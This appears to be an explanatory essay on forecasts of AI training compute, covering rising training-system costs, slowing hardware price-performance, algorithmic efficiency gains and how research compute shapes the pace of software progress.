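Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that a leading training system with about 100,000 H100 chips cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024. The 2026 system at Abilene, Texas, has 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips and costs $22 billion to $28 billion, so the cost grew about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure probably out of reach, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

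He estimates that training compute will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If spending then stops growing and price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold increase will take until about 2050. He also expects developers to run out of new text to train on around 2028, so the later increase would improve models less than the earlier one.

One objection is that the forecast leaves out falling profit margins. Nesov replies that margins make up at most about 60% of a system's cost, so removing them entirely would save 2.8 of the 22 years. Another commenter projects the supply of chips instead of spending. If the area of silicon produced grows 1.3-fold a year and performance per unit of area grows 1.2-fold, computing power grows 1.56-fold a year and takes 17 years to increase 2,000-fold. But unless silicon gets cheaper, this projection assumes that spending keeps growing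 slowly, because someone has to pay for the extra chips.

A gradual slowdown looks more likely than a sudden stop. finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has signed deals for about $900 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute, and expects to spend $452 billion of that by the end of 2030. Its compute expenses were $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and would have to grow by almost 50% a year to reach that total. This rate is a minimum, since Anthropic can sign more deals, but it is much slower than the 2.35-fold growth in Nesov's data.

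Epoch AI estimated a similar rate of spending growth from how long projects take. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result, and investors want to see results before they pay for the next increase. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing when Epoch wrote, and on the existing trend it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035, which implies that spending would grow about 1.5-fold a year. Epoch's figures are rough, and it acknowledges that the delay could be half as long. If spending grows 1.5-fold a year, price-performance will account for nearly half of the growth in training compute, and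 a slowdown in price-performance gains from 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold a year would delay a 2,000-fold increase in training compute by about three years.

Developers have also used less compute than Nesov expected. His 2025 post calculated that the 2026 systems could train a model with about 4 × 10^27 operations. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov guessed in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's next and largest model, due to start training in January 2027, would use about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If the largest run uses only a small part of a company's chips, the company can keep making its runs larger for a while after spending levels off. Epoch thought this could sustain fivefold growth for another year or two.

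### Hardware in longer-range forecasts

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy. She guessed how much compute this would take by making comparisons with the human brain. She assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling roughly a millionfold. The halving time has held up well, since it implies that price-performance grows 32% a year, close to the long-run trend for GPUs.

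The ceiling is probably too high for conventional chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate of the limit is 200 times the H100's energy efficiency. Even if chips that efficient were free, the computing an H100 does in five years would cost $15 in electricity, compared with about $33,000 for the chip and its electricity today. That is about 2,200 times cheaper, so a millionfold reduction would need much cheaper electricity or a different kind of computer. But even at Cotra's rate, a 2,200-fold improvement on the H100 would take until about 2050, so the ceiling matters little for forecasts of the next two decades.

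Allyn-Feuer and Sanders focus on the cost of running AI rather than training it. They estimate a 0.4% probability that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at no more than the cost of human labour. This estimate is the product of ten probabilities, including a 16% chance that running an AI system equivalent to a human worker will cost less than $25 an hour. If that step were certain and the other probabilities stayed the same, the estimate would rise about sixfold to 2.5%, which is still low.

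Spending more doesn't make an hour of AI work cheaper, so price-performance matters even during a spending boom. But software matters too. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year accounts for only a small part of this. These figures cover only things that models can already do, so they don't show how much a system equivalent to a human worker would cost at first.

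### Better algorithms

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that a model needs to reach a given level of ability. Forecasters often combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued and spending stayed constant, effective compute would grow 2,000-fold in 3.6 years if price-performance grew 1.4-fold a year, and in 3.9 years if it grew only 1.2-fold. On these figures, the hardware slowdown would delay that growth by about three months.

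Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in models' capabilities. Some of the evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. Three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). So the gains came from the later training. That training also uses compute, but backslashN notes a clarification that Anthropic's figure of 10^26 operations includes it.

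The compute for one training run can still understate the total compute used to develop a model, because it leaves out earlier experiments. It may also leave out the training of other models. Nesov suspects that one of Anthropic's 2026 models learned partly from the outputs of a larger model, which needed its own training run.

### How algorithmic progress depends on compute

Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A hardware slowdown could therefore slow algorithmic progress too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, represents this with an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

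pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Halving research compute would slow progress by 27% if labour stayed the same. Suppose a company's spending on research compute is constant for ten years. Its research compute would grow 29-fold if price-performance grew 1.4-fold a year, but only sixfold if it grew 1.2-fold a year. The equation implies that software progress at the end of the decade would be twice as fast in the first case as in the second. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the exponents are only one way to represent the relationship. But it suggests that the three-month delay above is too optimistic, because that calculation assumes that algorithmic progress stays at sixfold a year regardless of hardware gains.

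Slower hardware gains would take time to affect algorithmic progress. A commenter on Nesov's post guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, partly because the companies would learn to make better use of what they had.

Some measured algorithmic progress may also result from larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large models more than small ones. In his invented example, a 2026 model takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale of 10^25 operations, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient. If training compute stopped growing, companies would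 get the smaller gain. Davidson thinks the bias is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. The bias could be larger in estimates that compare methods over several years.

AI systems that do research could make up for some of the lost compute by adding labour. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI itself was responsible for 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, reasoning that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. AI systems also need chips to run, so slower price-performance gains would limit the supply of research labour as well as the number of experiments.
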